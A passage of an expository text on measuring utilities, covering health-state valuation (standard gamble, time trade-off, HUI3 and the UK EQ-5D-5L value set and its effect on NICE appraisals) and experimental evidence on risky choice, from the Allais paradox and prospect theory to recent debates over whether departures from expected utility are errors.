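In the health version of the standard gamble, a respondent imagines living in a state of health such as constant severe pain. She can stay in that state for certain, or accept a treatment that restores her to full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies p until she is indifferent between the two. With full health set to 1 and death to 0, this value of p is the utility of the painful state, just as 3/4 was the utility of Bangkok in the holiday example. Someone who would accept at most a 30% risk of death to escape the pain gives that state a utility of 0.7.

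Some states seem worse than death, and no value of p will make a respondent indifferent between them and a gamble on full health or death. The interviewer then asks the respondent to choose between certain death and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and the bad state otherwise. If the bad state has utility u, indifference means that 0 = p + (1 − p)u, so u = −p/(1 − p). A respondent who would rather die unless the chance of full health is at least 25% gives the state a utility of −1/3. This formula has no lower limit, so one respondent who demands a 99% chance contributes a utility of −99 to the average. Researchers usually rescale negative answers to prevent such extreme values, which departs from the theory.

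### Eight attributes and 972,000 states

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) describes a person's health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible states. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) reports two surveys in Hamilton, Ontario. The HUI3's developers used one to fit a function that scores every state and the other to test it. Respondents rated states on a "feeling thermometer" and answered standard gambles. Ratings are quicker to collect, and the developers converted them into utilities using the states measured both ways.

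The simplest scoring function would start at 1 and subtract a fixed amount for each problem. Because a severe problem has a large deduction on its own, the total for several can exceed 1. Two problems with deductions of 0.6 each would together subtract 1.2, giving a utility of −0.2, which is worse than death. Many people who would give up a lot to avoid either problem don't consider the combination worse than death. Adding an interaction term of −0.2 to the total deduction reduces it to 1.0, so the combination has a utility of 0, the same as death.

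HUI3 has an interaction of this kind built into its formula:

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is a multiplier for one attribute, which equals 1 when the person has no problem and falls as the problem gets worse. Pain that prevents most activities has a multiplier of 0.55, so on its own it gives a utility of 1.371 × 0.55 − 0.371 = 0.38, a reduction of 0.62. Needing another person's help for every task that involves the hands has a multiplier of 0.56 and reduces utility by 0.60. Someone with both problems has a utility of 1.371 × 0.55 × 0.56 − 0.371 = 0.05, a reduction of 0.95. The separate reductions add up to 1.22, so the interaction is −0.27.

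With all eight attributes at their worst, the formula gives −0.36. If we instead added up the utility lost to each problem on its own, the total loss would be 4.84 and the utility −3.84. HUI3 therefore can't be additive if the losses come from people with a single problem.

The multiplicative form assumes that people's preferences between gambles on any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. This is weaker than additive independence, because the other attributes may change how much is at stake in the gambles, as long as they do not change which gamble people prefer. The multiplicative form needs only one more number than the additive form, here the 1.371, but that number determines every interaction. If two problems separately lower utility by x and y, together they always lower it by x + y − xy/1.371. In HUI3, blindness and deafness each lower utility by 0.53 and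 together lower it by 0.86, so the formula implies that losing one's hearing lowers utility less for someone who is already blind. Many people would probably think the opposite, since a blind person relies on her hearing.

More flexible forms can represent this, at a price. The multilinear form gives every combination of attributes its own interaction. It keeps only the assumption that preferences between gambles on any single attribute do not depend on the rest. Generalised additive models, the kind that Braziunas and Boutilier work with, add up utilities for small groups of attributes that may overlap. Within a group, anything goes. For HUI3, the number of utilities or constants that researchers would have to estimate is:

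| Form | Numbers to estimate | Interactions it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 37 | None |
| Multiplicative | 38 | All, but one constant sets their size |
| Multilinear | 284 | A separate constant for each combination of attributes |
| Generalised additive, all pairs | 635 | Any between two attributes, none special to three or more |
| Unrestricted | 971,999 | Any |

Each of the first three forms is a special case of the next. The generalised additive form is more flexible than the multilinear one in some respects, although it excludes interactions that arise only among three problems. But an analyst can choose its groups freely, from single attributes, which makes it additive, to all eight at once, which makes it unrestricted. An analyst who suspects that only vision and hearing interact can add one group for those two and estimate 25 extra numbers instead of 598.

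The multiplicative function predicts average utilities well for states that it was not fitted to. Across 73 such states in the test survey, its scores and the directly measured utilities had an intraclass correlation of 0.88. This measure is stricter than an ordinary correlation because it also falls if the formula is consistently too high or too low. The match is impressive for a formula with only 38 parameters, but it concerns averages over respondents, so it doesn't show that the formula describes any one person. It also doesn't show that a multiplicative function predicts better than an additive one, because an additive function fitted to combinations of problems, instead of to single ones, might have predicted the utilities nearly as well. The multilinear and generalised additive forms have no comparable result on those 73 states.

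### The United Kingdom's additive weights

The most widely used health questionnaire in Britain is the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each, so it can describe 3,125 states of health. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, March 2026) gives a utility for each state, based on 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of adults.

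The interviews used time trade-off rather than gambles. The respondent compares ten years in a state with a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent judges the two equally good. If seven healthy years are as good as ten years in the state, the state's utility is 0.7. Health economists have largely moved away from gambles, partly because they doubt that respondents judge probabilities well or value gambles by their expected utility.

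For states that a respondent considers worse than death, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in that state. If the respondent considers the full twenty years as good as four healthy years, then 10 + 10u = 4, so the state's utility u is −0.6. The lowest possible answer, zero healthy years, gives a utility of −1. Some respondents would go lower if they could, so the statistical model, a Tobit regression, treats −1 as "−1 or less".

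*UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) set out the study's plan in advance. Each respondent would value ten states, and the study would cover 102. The main model would have 20 parameters, each giving the utility lost at one of the levels below the best on one of the five dimensions. A state's utility would be 1 minus the sum of its losses.

The plan allowed for some interactions. The British value set for the older three-level questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, comes from interviews in 1993 and includes a non-additive term that health economists call N3. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) explains that this term subtracts 0.269 once from any state with an extreme problem, however many extreme problems there are. The old set also subtracts 0.081 once from any state other than full health. Extreme pain alone therefore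 lowers utility by 0.74, to 0.26, and extreme anxiety alone lowers it by 0.59, to 0.41. Together they lower it by 0.97 rather than 1.32. As in HUI3, the second severe problem lowers utility by less than the first.

Rowen and colleagues said they would test terms like N3 on the new data, which capture the combined effect of having more than one dimension at a severe or extreme level. They would keep a term only if it was statistically significant, held up across different models and subsets of the data, had a sensible sign and size, and improved the model's performance. The final value set has no such term, so evidently none met these conditions. *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, which uses the value set to score a health survey, describes the scoring as additive and relies only on the published utility decrements for each dimension.

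This is weak evidence that people's values are additive. Five dimensions with four levels of problems each allow 160 interactions between pairs of problems, and 102 states are too few to estimate those as well as the 20 utility losses from individual problems. Rowen and colleagues say they did not choose the states to estimate interactions. They knew of no evidence that interactions were needed, and estimating them all would have taken an unmanageable number of states. Critics of an earlier value set for England had objected that it left out interactions, especially at the worst levels.

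An additive function can look adequate here, though it fails badly for HUI3, because most of the 102 states it is fitted to combine several problems. If each additional problem lowers utility by less than the one before, the regression gives a reduction for each problem somewhere between its effect alone and its effect on top of four others. The worst state in the new set has a utility of −0.567, so the five worst levels together lower utility by 1.567, an average of about 0.31 each. If the effects do diminish, those weights would be too small for a patient whose only problem is extreme pain and too large for the last problem of a patient who has all five. Both errors could be modest for the average patient and still matter for a particular disease.

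The weights for severe states also depend on how researchers collect and model the answers. The earlier value set for England used the same questionnaire and was also additive, but it gave the worst state a weight of only −0.285. It combined time trade-offs with choices between pairs of states, and reviewers worried that so many answers fell on round values such as 0, 0.5 and 1. *EQ-5D population norms for England* finds that the two sets give equivalent averages for the general population, within a margin of 0.03, but diverge for severe illness. Presentation-independence therefore holds well enough for the common, mild states but not for severe ones.

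### Years as something to add up

A utility measures how good a state of health is, but most treatments also affect how long people live. Health economists combine the two by multiplying the utility of each state by the years spent in it and adding the results over a person's life. The unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Four years at a utility of 0.5 and two years in full health both come to 2 QALYs.

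This is additive utility again, with each year as an outcome variable. The value of a year may depend on the person's health in that year, but not on how many such years came before or will follow. If utility is proportional to duration, a person should be indifferent between ten more years for certain and an even chance of twenty years or immediate death. She should also be willing to give up the same share of her remaining life to cure an illness, whether she has two years left or forty.

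People often don't behave this way when the remaining lifespan is short. In *Speech and Survival* (1981), McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker asked healthy volunteers about cancer of the larynx, for which surgery offered better odds of survival but took away normal speech. Many would give up some years of life to keep their voice, but hardly any would when they were offered less than about five years.

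Very bad states cause the opposite problem. *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival* (Sutherland et al., 1982) found that some people would accept a short period in a severe state but not a long one, and called the turning point the "maximal endurable time". For such a person, the first months have positive value and later ones have negative value, so no single utility for the state can be right. A weight from a question about ten years would be too low for the first months and too high for the later ones.

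Time trade-off assumes that value is proportional to time even before any QALYs are calculated. Going from "seven healthy years equal ten years in pain" to a utility of 0.7 assumes that seven healthy years are worth 70% as much as ten. Suppose a person values additional years less and less, so that T years in a state are worth √T times the state's utility. If she equates four healthy years with ten in the state, its utility is √4/√10, or about 0.63, but the standard calculation gives 4/10, or 0.4.

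Analysts also use answers to the ten-year question for periods much longer than ten years. Biz and colleagues examined models from 37 official appraisals of medicines. Almost all concerned chronic conditions, with time horizons from ten years to a lifetime, and the longest was 80 years. The weights apply at those horizons only to the extent that proportionality holds.

### What new weights do to old decisions

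The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. It divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs the treatment brings, and a lower cost per QALY makes approval more likely. In April, NICE opened a consultation on replacing the 1993 weights with the new ones (*EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). It confirmed the switch on 27 August, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the trade association of the British drug industry.

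Biz and colleagues had estimated the effect by re-running 39 past decisions with the new weights and leaving everything else in the models alone. The median changes were large:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Extra QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, life extended | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, life not extended | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

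The middle row combines seven decisions in which cost per QALY fell with four in which it rose. In the other two rows, cost per QALY moved in the direction shown for every decision.

This happens because the new weights are higher on average and closer together. Suppose the weight for one state of illness rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and the weight for a milder state rises from 0.8 to 0.85, although patients' experience of both states is unchanged. A drug that gives two extra years in the worse state now brings 1.3 QALYs instead of 1, an increase of 30%. A drug that moves a patient from the worse state to the milder one for two years now brings 0.4 QALYs instead of 0.6, a decrease of a third.

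The data don't establish that the British have come to care more about survival and less about quality of life. Biz and colleagues point out that the two value sets differ in their respondents, valuation methods and statistical models, and the questionnaires differ too. The form of the utility function probably also contributes to the change. The N3 term applied to 211 of the 243 states in the old questionnaire, and 210 of those had values below 0.5. A treatment that relieved a patient's only extreme problem received a bonus of 0.269 on top of the improvement itself. The new additive weights contain no such bonus, so some of the QALYs that quality-of-life treatments lost may have come from an interaction that only the old model included.

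Some of the change in relative weights may well be real. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, notes that anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less. Attitudes to mental health have changed a lot since 1993. Weights that were right for one generation can be wrong for the next, so circumstance-independence across three decades is a strong assumption.

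OHE also raises the problem that value sets come from people thinking about their own health, but appraisals use them to decide whom the health service should help. When researchers ask how the health service should spend money on patients near the end of life, many respondents prefer improving quality of life to extending it, whereas the new weights push NICE's decisions towards extending life. Neither set of answers need be mistaken, because people were answering different questions.

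NICE acknowledges that the change may disadvantage people with some chronic and disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, but it doesn't expect a significant loss of access. The QALY gains in the worst-affected group were mostly very small, so a modest price cut could restore the old cost per QALY. The 58.8% figure is also based on only 11 decisions. Lamb is less confident. The trade association's analysis of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. The industry has an obvious interest in reporting this, but its analysis agrees with NICE's on which treatments lose out.

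### Correcting the answers

The standard gamble tends to give higher utilities than the time trade-off, so people seem less willing to risk death for a cure than to give up years of life for one. The two methods would give the same utilities if people valued gambles by expected utility and valued years of life in proportion to their number.

*A New Explanation for the Difference Between Time Trade-Off Utilities and Standard Gamble Utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) attributes the difference to several biases. In the gamble, the respondent takes her current state as the starting point, so she sees death as a loss and weighs it heavily. She also gives a small risk of death more weight than its probability warrants. Both biases make her demand a higher chance of success, which raises the measured utility. In the time trade-off, reluctance to lose years also raises the measured utility, but diminishing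 returns to time lower it, as in the square-root example. These errors partly cancel, which is a respectable argument for the time trade-off, though they need not cancel for every state or every person.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a more direct remedy in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They argue that expected utility may be the right standard for making a decision on a patient's behalf even if it poorly describes how she answers questions. They therefore recommend using a realistic model of choice to infer her utilities from her answers, then applying expected utility to make the decision.

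Their model is prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses from a starting point and distort probabilities. Let w⁺(p) be the weight a person gives to a probability p of a gain, and w⁻(1 − p) the weight she gives to the remaining probability of a loss. Let λ be how much more a loss matters to her than a gain of the same size. Full health is a gain of 1 − u over her current state, and death is a loss of u. She is indifferent when:

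w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Solving for u gives the corrected utility:

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

With no distortion and λ = 1, this reduces to u = p, the ordinary reading of the gamble. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker instead took typical values from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, including a λ of 2.25. The corrections are then very large:

| Chance of full health at indifference | Ordinary utility | Corrected utility |
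|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Correcting for distorted probabilities alone would lower a utility of 0.9 to 0.81, and correcting for the extra weight on losses lowers it further. The estimated loss from full health rises from a tenth to more than a third, so the estimated benefit of a drug that cures the state without extending life more than triples.

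Their evidence for the correction is an experiment that compared fixing the sure outcome and varying the probability, as the standard gamble does, with fixing the probability and varying the sure outcome. Under expected utility, the two methods should give the same results. The results differed, but the difference disappeared after correction. This supports the correction for the group as a whole, but it is less clear that the same numbers suit everyone. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money, and a patient contemplating death may feel a loss more or less strongly than they did. The proposal also makes the disputed assumption that distorting probabilities is an error rather than something a person would stand by.

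Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker offer their formula for cases where nobody can go back and discuss the answers with the respondent. The British interviews included a limited form of that discussion. After the ten time trade-offs, the interviewer showed each participant the ranking their answers implied and asked which values they would reconsider, and the analysts dropped those values. This can catch a slip that ranks a worse state above a better one, but not a bias that shifts all ten values in the same direction, because the ranking would still look right.

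## Choices between money gambles

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker corrected health utilities using figures from experiments with money. Money gambles are also the cleanest test of whether people's preferences are linear in probabilities, because the outcomes differ only in amount and the experimenter states the odds.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles. In the first, option A gives $1 million for certain, while option B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C gives an 11% chance of $1 million and option D gives a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people choose A over B and D over C, a combination that no utility function can explain.

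We can set the utility of nothing to 0 and of $1 million to 1, and call the utility of $5 million k. Under expected utility, choosing A over B means 1 > 0.10k + 0.89, so k is less than 1.1. Choosing D over C means 0.10k > 0.11, so k is more than 1.1.

Numbered lottery tickets make the conflict easier to see:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
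| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

On the first eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the other 89, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. By the Independence axiom, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. An analyst who assumes expected utility will get a different k from each of the two questions.

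Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a related pattern in 1979, now called the common ratio effect. Most respondents (80%) preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Someone who maximizes expected utility would not reverse their preference in this way, because the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four.

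### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, replaces both parts of the expected utility formula, with a value function v for gains and losses and a weighting function w for probabilities. In the version they published in 1992, the value function is:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

With α below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and λ is again the extra weight on losses. The weighting function is:

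w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Their typical estimates were 2.25 for λ, 0.88 for α, and 0.61 for γ with gains (0.69 with losses). With γ at 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain counts as 5.5%, a 10% chance as 19%, a 50% chance as 42%, a 90% chance as 71%, and a 99% chance as 91%.

When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version ranks them from best to worst. The weight on the best gain is w of its probability. The weight on each of the others is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better. In Allais's first choice, B is therefore worth 0.186k + (0.912 − 0.186), and a person prefers A if k is below about 1.47. In the second, she prefers D if 0.186k exceeds 0.195, which requires k above about 1.05. Any k between 1.05 and 1.47 produces the Allais pattern. This range exists because going from 99% to 100% adds almost nine percentage points of weight,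 while going from 10% to 11% adds less than one.

But the typical value function does not put k in that range. With α at 0.88, $5 million is worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million, so the theory predicts B and D. Tversky and Kahneman fitted α to sums of a few hundred dollars, and there is little reason to expect the same curve to fit millions. Their estimates do reproduce the common ratio effect. If the 3,000 has a value of 1, the 4,000 has a value of 1.29, and an 80% chance of it is worth 0.61 × 1.29 = 0.78, less than the certain 3,000. When both probabilities are divided by four, the gamble on 4,000 is worth 0.26 × 1.29 = 0.34 and the gamble on 3,000 is worth 0.29, so the theory predicts a switch to the larger prize.

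### Dropping one assumption at a time

Allais chose his example to make expected utility fail, so it is little evidence of how often the theory fails in ordinary choices. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They fitted several models to about 90% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Neural networks learned the shape of the utility and weighting functions, so a model could not fail merely because the researchers had chosen the wrong curve.

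Accuracy here is the share of test pairs for which a model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose:

| Model | How it treats a gamble | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Adds up utility × probability | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Adds up utility × weighted probability | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted network | Predicts the choice from both gambles at once | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Blends two utility and two weighting functions, depending on both gambles | 84.15% |

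Each of the first three models includes the one above it as a special case, so the gain from one to the next measures how much worse an assumption makes the predictions. Allowing for people distorting probabilities gained less than one percentage point. Peterson and colleagues also tried an intermediate model, in which a gamble's value could be any function of its own payoffs and probabilities. By their main measure, the squared error in predicted choice shares, this model improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. The largest improvement came from the next step, letting the contents of one gamble affect how people value the other.

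This is a failure of menu-independence, and in these data assuming menu-independence hurt predictions more than assuming linearity in probabilities. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), a commentary on the study, treats this failure as the key problem with popular models of choice. Peterson and colleagues found that letting the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only marginally, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles improved them a great deal.

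Their mixture model puts this in a form that people can interpret. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that shows loss aversion, and two probability weighting functions, one linear and one that overweights small probabilities. Two neural networks take both gambles as input and set how the functions are blended, based mostly on the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how spread out the payoffs are. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model doesn't use these functions and instead predicts that a fixed share of choices will go to the worse gamble. The learned curves look much like the classic ones, but each applies only to some problems, so the model has no single utility function for money.

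Some of this context-dependence may reflect how hard the gambles are to compare more than how people value them. All the models that assign a value to each gamble use the logit rule with a constant sensitivity, but people make more errors on some pairs than on others. Participants answered each problem five times in a row, so *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) could check their consistency. Across 948 problems that offered a choice between a sure payment and a simple gamble, the share of people who gave inconsistent answers rose with the gamble's variance (correlation 0.53). A model with one fixed sensitivity can fit such differences only by changing the utilities, while the unrestricted network can fit them without attributing them to any cause.

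### Good predictions from wrong weights

Expected utility's weights could be far from right even though it came within 3.4 percentage points of the best model, because predicting a choice requires only the order of the two options.

Suppose someone weighs probabilities by the 1992 curve and values $400 at 0.42 on a scale where nothing is 0 and $1,000 is 1. An experimenter repeatedly offers her a choice between $400 for certain and a chance of $1,000, varying the chance each time. She switches to the gamble when the chance reaches 50%, because she gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42. An analyst who assumes expected utility concludes that she values $400 at 0.50, and correctly predicts all these choices.

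The analyst then has to choose for her between a 10% chance of $1,000 and a 22% chance of $400. The analyst values $400 at 0.50, which makes the first gamble worth 0.10 and the second 0.11, so the analyst picks the second. The woman would pick the first, which is worth 0.19 to her, while the second is worth 0.11. The first is also better if we use her true value for $400, which is 0.42, and leave the probabilities undistorted, since the second is then worth only 0.22 × 0.42 = 0.09. So the analyst's choice is wrong whether we think the distortion is a mistake or something to respect. The analyst could not have detected the error from the original questions, because they all compared a gamble with a certain amount.

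The 3.4 points are also an average over a particular mix of problems. Peterson and colleagues found the largest gaps between expected utility and their best model in problems where one gamble was plainly better than the other, and in problems where people chose between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. A system that mostly faced the second kind of problem would do worse than the average suggests.

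### Guessing in the online data

Peterson and colleagues recruited participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on these online choices could predict laboratory choices, and vice versa. A network trained on an earlier laboratory dataset had a mean squared error (times 100) of 0.53 on unseen laboratory problems and 2.77 on unseen online ones. A network trained on the online dataset had an error of 1.30 on unseen online problems and 1.94 on the laboratory ones. If both groups had chosen in the same way, the network trained on the much larger online dataset should have predicted the laboratory choices well.

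The laboratory and online results differed most when one gamble stochastically dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. In the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominant gamble in nearly all such problems, compared with between 62% and 97% online.

Thomas and colleagues could account for more than half of the discrepancy by adding noise to the laboratory model. They treated about 28% of online participants as guessing and made the rest less decisive by multiplying the log-odds of their choices by 0.62. If 95% of people would pick a gamble in the laboratory, the adjusted model predicts that 76% would pick it online.

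Noise of this kind pulls every choice towards an even split but does not change which option most people favour. It therefore distorts the fitted utilities more than the accuracy figures, because the size of the utilities depends on how lopsided the choices are. It also makes the role of context harder to judge, because the mixture model's fixed error rate for plainly worse gambles may describe inattentive participants better than it describes how people value money.

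Besides larger datasets, psychological theory can also help predict choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict choices in 60 new problems, some with unknown odds or with feedback after each round. Each entry's score was the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winner, which combined machine learning with the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), scored 23.7. A purely behavioural model based heavily on BEAST came second with 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came sixteenth of twenty.

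*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to two large datasets. The winning hybrid, now called BEAST-GB, predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It also generalised to new experimental settings, where the online network had done poorly.

This success is a problem for anyone who wants to learn utility weights. BEAST starts from the expected value of each gamble in dollars and adds the results of simulated draws, as if people imagined how each gamble might turn out and tried to avoid regret. If that is roughly what people do, a curve fitted to their choices reflects both how much they value money and how they happened to imagine the draws. Predicting choices better does not separate the two, and a system that acts for someone needs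 to know only how much they value money.

### Lotteries without risk

Whether to keep or remove the distortion depends on whether it is a mistake. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to test this by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as one in which 90 boxes held $25 and ten held nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes for certain, which is $22.50 in this example. Because the mirror involves no risk, a participant's attitude to risk cannot justify valuing it at any other amount.

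With the lotteries, participants showed the fourfold pattern: they valued unlikely gains above their expected value and likely gains below it, and did the opposite with losses. The pattern was 97% as strong with the mirrors, which carried no risk, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who deviated more from expected value on lotteries also deviated more on mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from shortcuts people use to value something complicated, and that policy should not accommodate it.

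Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) re-analysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Uri Simonsohn reports on the research blog Data Colada that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of the same amount.

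Simonsohn also shows how careless answers could produce the pattern. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will give $12.50 on average. If a quarter of participants do this and everyone else states the expected value, the average answer is $5 instead of $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25, and $20 instead of $22.50 for a 90% chance. Unlikely gains then look overvalued and likely gains undervalued, even if no participant distorts probabilities.

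Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of the mirrors still departed from expected value in the predicted direction in all ten tasks that measure the pattern. About three quarters of the departures were in that direction, and valuations of lotteries and mirrors were still correlated. The comprehension questions were also meant to teach. Participants had to correct each mistake before continuing, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went through them.

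The last point is fair, and it makes 75% a poor estimate of how many people were still confused when the experiment began. The argument from averages is weaker. Answers on a task worth $2.50 can be too high by much more than they can be too low, so random answers would also skew the average, and careless people would be careless with both lotteries and mirrors. Oprea can reply that low effort is part of complexity. But then the results are relevant to earlier experiments only if participants in those experiments were about as careless, and the incoherent answers suggest that they were not.

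Simple choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers pull the results towards an even split. Studies using such choices have still produced conflicting results. Data Colada reports that George Wu found people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea cites a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

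Peter Wakker, who helped devise the correction for health utilities, raises a different objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025). He accepts that people can make the same errors when no risk is involved, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky called the theory's consequences "normatively unacceptable" and traced them to general features of perception, such as judging temperature by comparison with what one is used to. If people misjudge riskless quantities in the same way, that supports their account.

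Evidence from perception fits this view. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) explains the curve as a sensible response to imprecise internal signals about probability. Its model fits gambling choices and also people's judgments of what percentage of dots on a screen had a certain colour, a task with nothing of value at stake. In a new dot task, changing which percentages came up most often shifted people's estimates towards the new common values. If the same happens with gambles, a correction based on one fixed curve will be wrong for someone who has recently seen a different range of odds.

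### Three tests that disagree

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying choices that a well-informed helper could improve. The first is to ask people to state the odds and payments, and discard the choices of those who get them wrong. The second is to ask people how confident they are in each choice. The third, which Oprea used, is to check whether the same pattern appears in riskless tasks that have a right answer.

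In the main experiment, 999 people chose between sure payments and chances to win $30. The sure payment was worth $1 more than the gamble's expected value in half the choices and $1 less in the other half, so someone indifferent to risk would have taken it half the time. Participants took it 74% of the time. When the experimenters multiplied all the probabilities by 0.2, the share who took the safer option fell by 15 points, which is the common ratio effect.

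The three tests gave conflicting verdicts on these patterns:

- Misunderstanding did not explain them. People who stated the odds and payments correctly took the sure payment slightly more often than those who did not (75% against 67%), and their common ratio effect was larger.
- Low confidence went with less aversion to risk and a smaller common ratio effect, so by this test the people who lack the patterns are the ones who need help.
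- The riskless tasks produced similar patterns, which implies that the patterns are errors. But the patterns shrank sharply once Bernheim and colleagues looked only at people who understood that there was no risk.

The first test is the most trustworthy of the three, but it misses some errors. In the riskless tasks, where choosing the smaller amount is objectively a mistake, many people who filled in the odds and payments correctly still chose it. Confidence is hard to interpret because people may report doubt when they only mean that they don't know whether they will win. Enke and Graeber asked people who gave this reason what they meant, and about three quarters said that not knowing the payoff made them unsure which option they preferred.

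Enke and Graeber suggest that some departures from expected utility come from people's uncertainty about their own preferences, rather than from errors or values. Someone who does not know exactly how averse to risk she is may sensibly lean towards a moderate answer, and a helper with the same information could do no better. An analyst would then learn less about her values than the number of her choices suggests, and asking more questions of the same kind may not help.

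### Showing people the broken axiom

Another approach is to show people the conflict and see how they respond. Savage himself gave the Allais answers when he first saw the problem. He then listed the options by ticket number, as in the table above, decided that his second answer had been a mistake, and changed it.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave students written arguments for and against Savage's axiom, and most of those who had violated it continued to do so. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for Savage in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Their participants first chose which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then chose between lotteries, and finally saw where their lottery choices conflicted with those axioms. They could change the lottery choices, give up the axiom or leave the conflict alone. Many had endorsed the standard axioms,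 and when they resolved a conflict, they usually changed their lottery choices.

This is better evidence of error than the mirrors provide, because it concerns risky choices and lets people judge for themselves. But an abstract rule can sound attractive before people see what it requires, and people who have just endorsed one may feel pressure to be consistent. Together, the studies suggest that some violations are mistakes and that some people stand by theirs, so correcting everyone's choices in the same way would override the second group's preferences.

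### Caring about risk as such

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people in the second group can be perfectly rational. She points out that expected utility can represent aversion to risk only as diminishing returns, where someone turns down a gamble because the extra prize would add less than the first. But a person may think a second life saved matters exactly as much as the first and still prefer saving one person for certain to an even chance of saving two or none, because they want to make sure that someone survives.

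Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility gives this concern its own function, r. For a gamble that gives the better outcome with probability p:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

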